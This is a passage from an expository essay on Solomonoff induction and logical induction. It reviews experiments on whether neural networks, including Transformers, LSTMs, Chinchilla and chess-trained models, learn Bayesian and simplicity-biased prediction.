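The rule about checking cases is missing because no computable method can follow it for all general claims in mathematics and also approach a fully consistent set of beliefs. Solomonoff induction can approach certainty that all ravens are black only because it isn't computable.

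Logical induction also covers much of what Solomonoff induction does. If a logical inductor ran forever, the beliefs it converged to would give every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff induction gives it. The same proof that applies to the mixture would then put a fixed bound on its total extra loss. So a theory designed for limited reasoners yields Solomonoff's main guarantee in the limit. Nobody can derive the rules about unproved claims from Solomonoff induction, which counts against the view that it contains all of epistemology.

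Logical induction is no better as practical advice, however. Most of its guarantees concern the distant future and set no useful deadline, so its probabilities may be terrible for as long as anyone uses it. "Logical Induction" describes the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and says that it wastes resources and doesn't "think about what to think about". The woman with two job offers would still have to work out for herself when to stop deliberating.

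### Networks trained on the output of programs

Neural networks have limited time and memory, so experiments on them can test whether a limited reasoner learns anything like these rules from prediction. Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train networks to imitate Solomonoff induction directly. Random programs produce outputs with the probabilities in Solomonoff's prior, so a network with enough capacity would make the same forecasts as Solomonoff induction if it minimised log loss on those outputs.

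The researchers generated random programs in a language with seven instructions and ran each for up to 1,000 steps, with 200 memory cells and at most 256 symbols of output. They trained five types of network in three sizes for 500,000 rounds of 128 sequences each, then tested them on 6,000 new sequences. Larger networks predicted better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. Nobody could calculate the ideal's loss, so the researchers calculated a rather loose upper limit on it from the programs that had produced the sequences. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit.

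A more exact test used sequences in which each symbol depends on a varying number of recent ones. The best possible predictor for these sequences is known, and the largest Transformers and LSTMs matched it. The Transformer is the design behind today's large language models, and the LSTM is an older design that keeps a running memory of its input. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar work in which networks predicted the tosses of a coin whose bias changed at unknown times. Over 256 tosses, their total loss was within roughly a hundredth of a bit of the exact Bayesian forecaster's. Like that forecaster, the networks revised their forecasts quickly after each change.

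The networks didn't generalize very far. Training on program outputs raised the Transformers' accuracy only slightly on fifteen other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string. On sequences of 1,024 symbols instead of 256, the Transformers failed badly, while the LSTMs got worse more gradually. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, suggest that the Transformers failed because they had never seen the codes for positions after the 256th. A person who understood the rule for updating on coin tosses could still apply it at toss 257. The networks had therefore matched the rule without holding it, in the sense used in the section on trusting sources.

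Large language models, which learn mostly from text that people wrote, give mixed evidence. Genewein and colleagues report that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained only on text, compressed image data to 48.0% of its original size and audio to 21.0%. PNG and FLAC, formats designed for images and audio, compressed the same data to 61.7% and 30.3%. This suggests that the model had learned to find many kinds of patterns. But its parameters would take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the test data took up only one. When the model's size is counted, as code length is in Solomonoff induction, ordinary compressors do far better.

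The review also cites an experiment by Falck and colleagues that directly tested a rule of Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian who gives heads 60% can't expect to give it 65% later on average, because then the forecast should already be 65%. They found that leading language models systematically broke this rule when learning from examples in a prompt. The result shows that real training had fallen short, but it doesn't refute the theory, because a network is guaranteed to follow the rule only if its training succeeds perfectly.

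### Do networks prefer simple answers?

Other researchers have looked for Occam's razor in untrained networks. In a 2025 paper that Sterkenburg discusses, Mingard and colleagues gave a network random parameters and recorded which function of seven yes-or-no inputs it computed. There are 2^128 such functions, so a uniformly random choice would practically never produce a simple one like "always yes", but random parameters strongly favored simple functions. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K was its compressed length under a standard algorithm. Mingard and colleagues suggest that networks generalize well because real data are simple in a similar way.

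Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but doubts that Solomonoff induction helps to explain it. The network is biased toward what one particular compressor can shorten, and whether this bias works depends on the data. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes a related objection to using ordinary compression as evidence, because a compressor can exploit statistical regularity without measuring program length. For example, a short program can print the digits of π, but an ordinary compressor shortens them no more than it would random digits.

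None of these experiments tests whether a network can learn when to stop computing, because the networks passed every symbol through the same layers. An experiment on chess comes closer to testing provisional odds. Genewein and colleagues describe how Ruoss and colleagues trained Transformers on 530 million positions from 10 million games, each with a value from the chess engine Stockfish 16. The engine calculates these values by searching through many possible continuations. The networks learned to estimate them without searching, played strongly, and solved difficult puzzles they had not seen. Even the largest network, with 270 million parameters, was weaker than the engine.

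An engine's conclusion about a position is the result of a calculation, like a distant digit of π, and the networks learned to estimate it well without doing the calculation. A limited reasoner can therefore learn this rule from prediction. Given the same data, Solomonoff's mixture would come to reproduce the engine's full calculation and would not need to estimate the result, because the mixture runs every program and the engine is a program of finite length.
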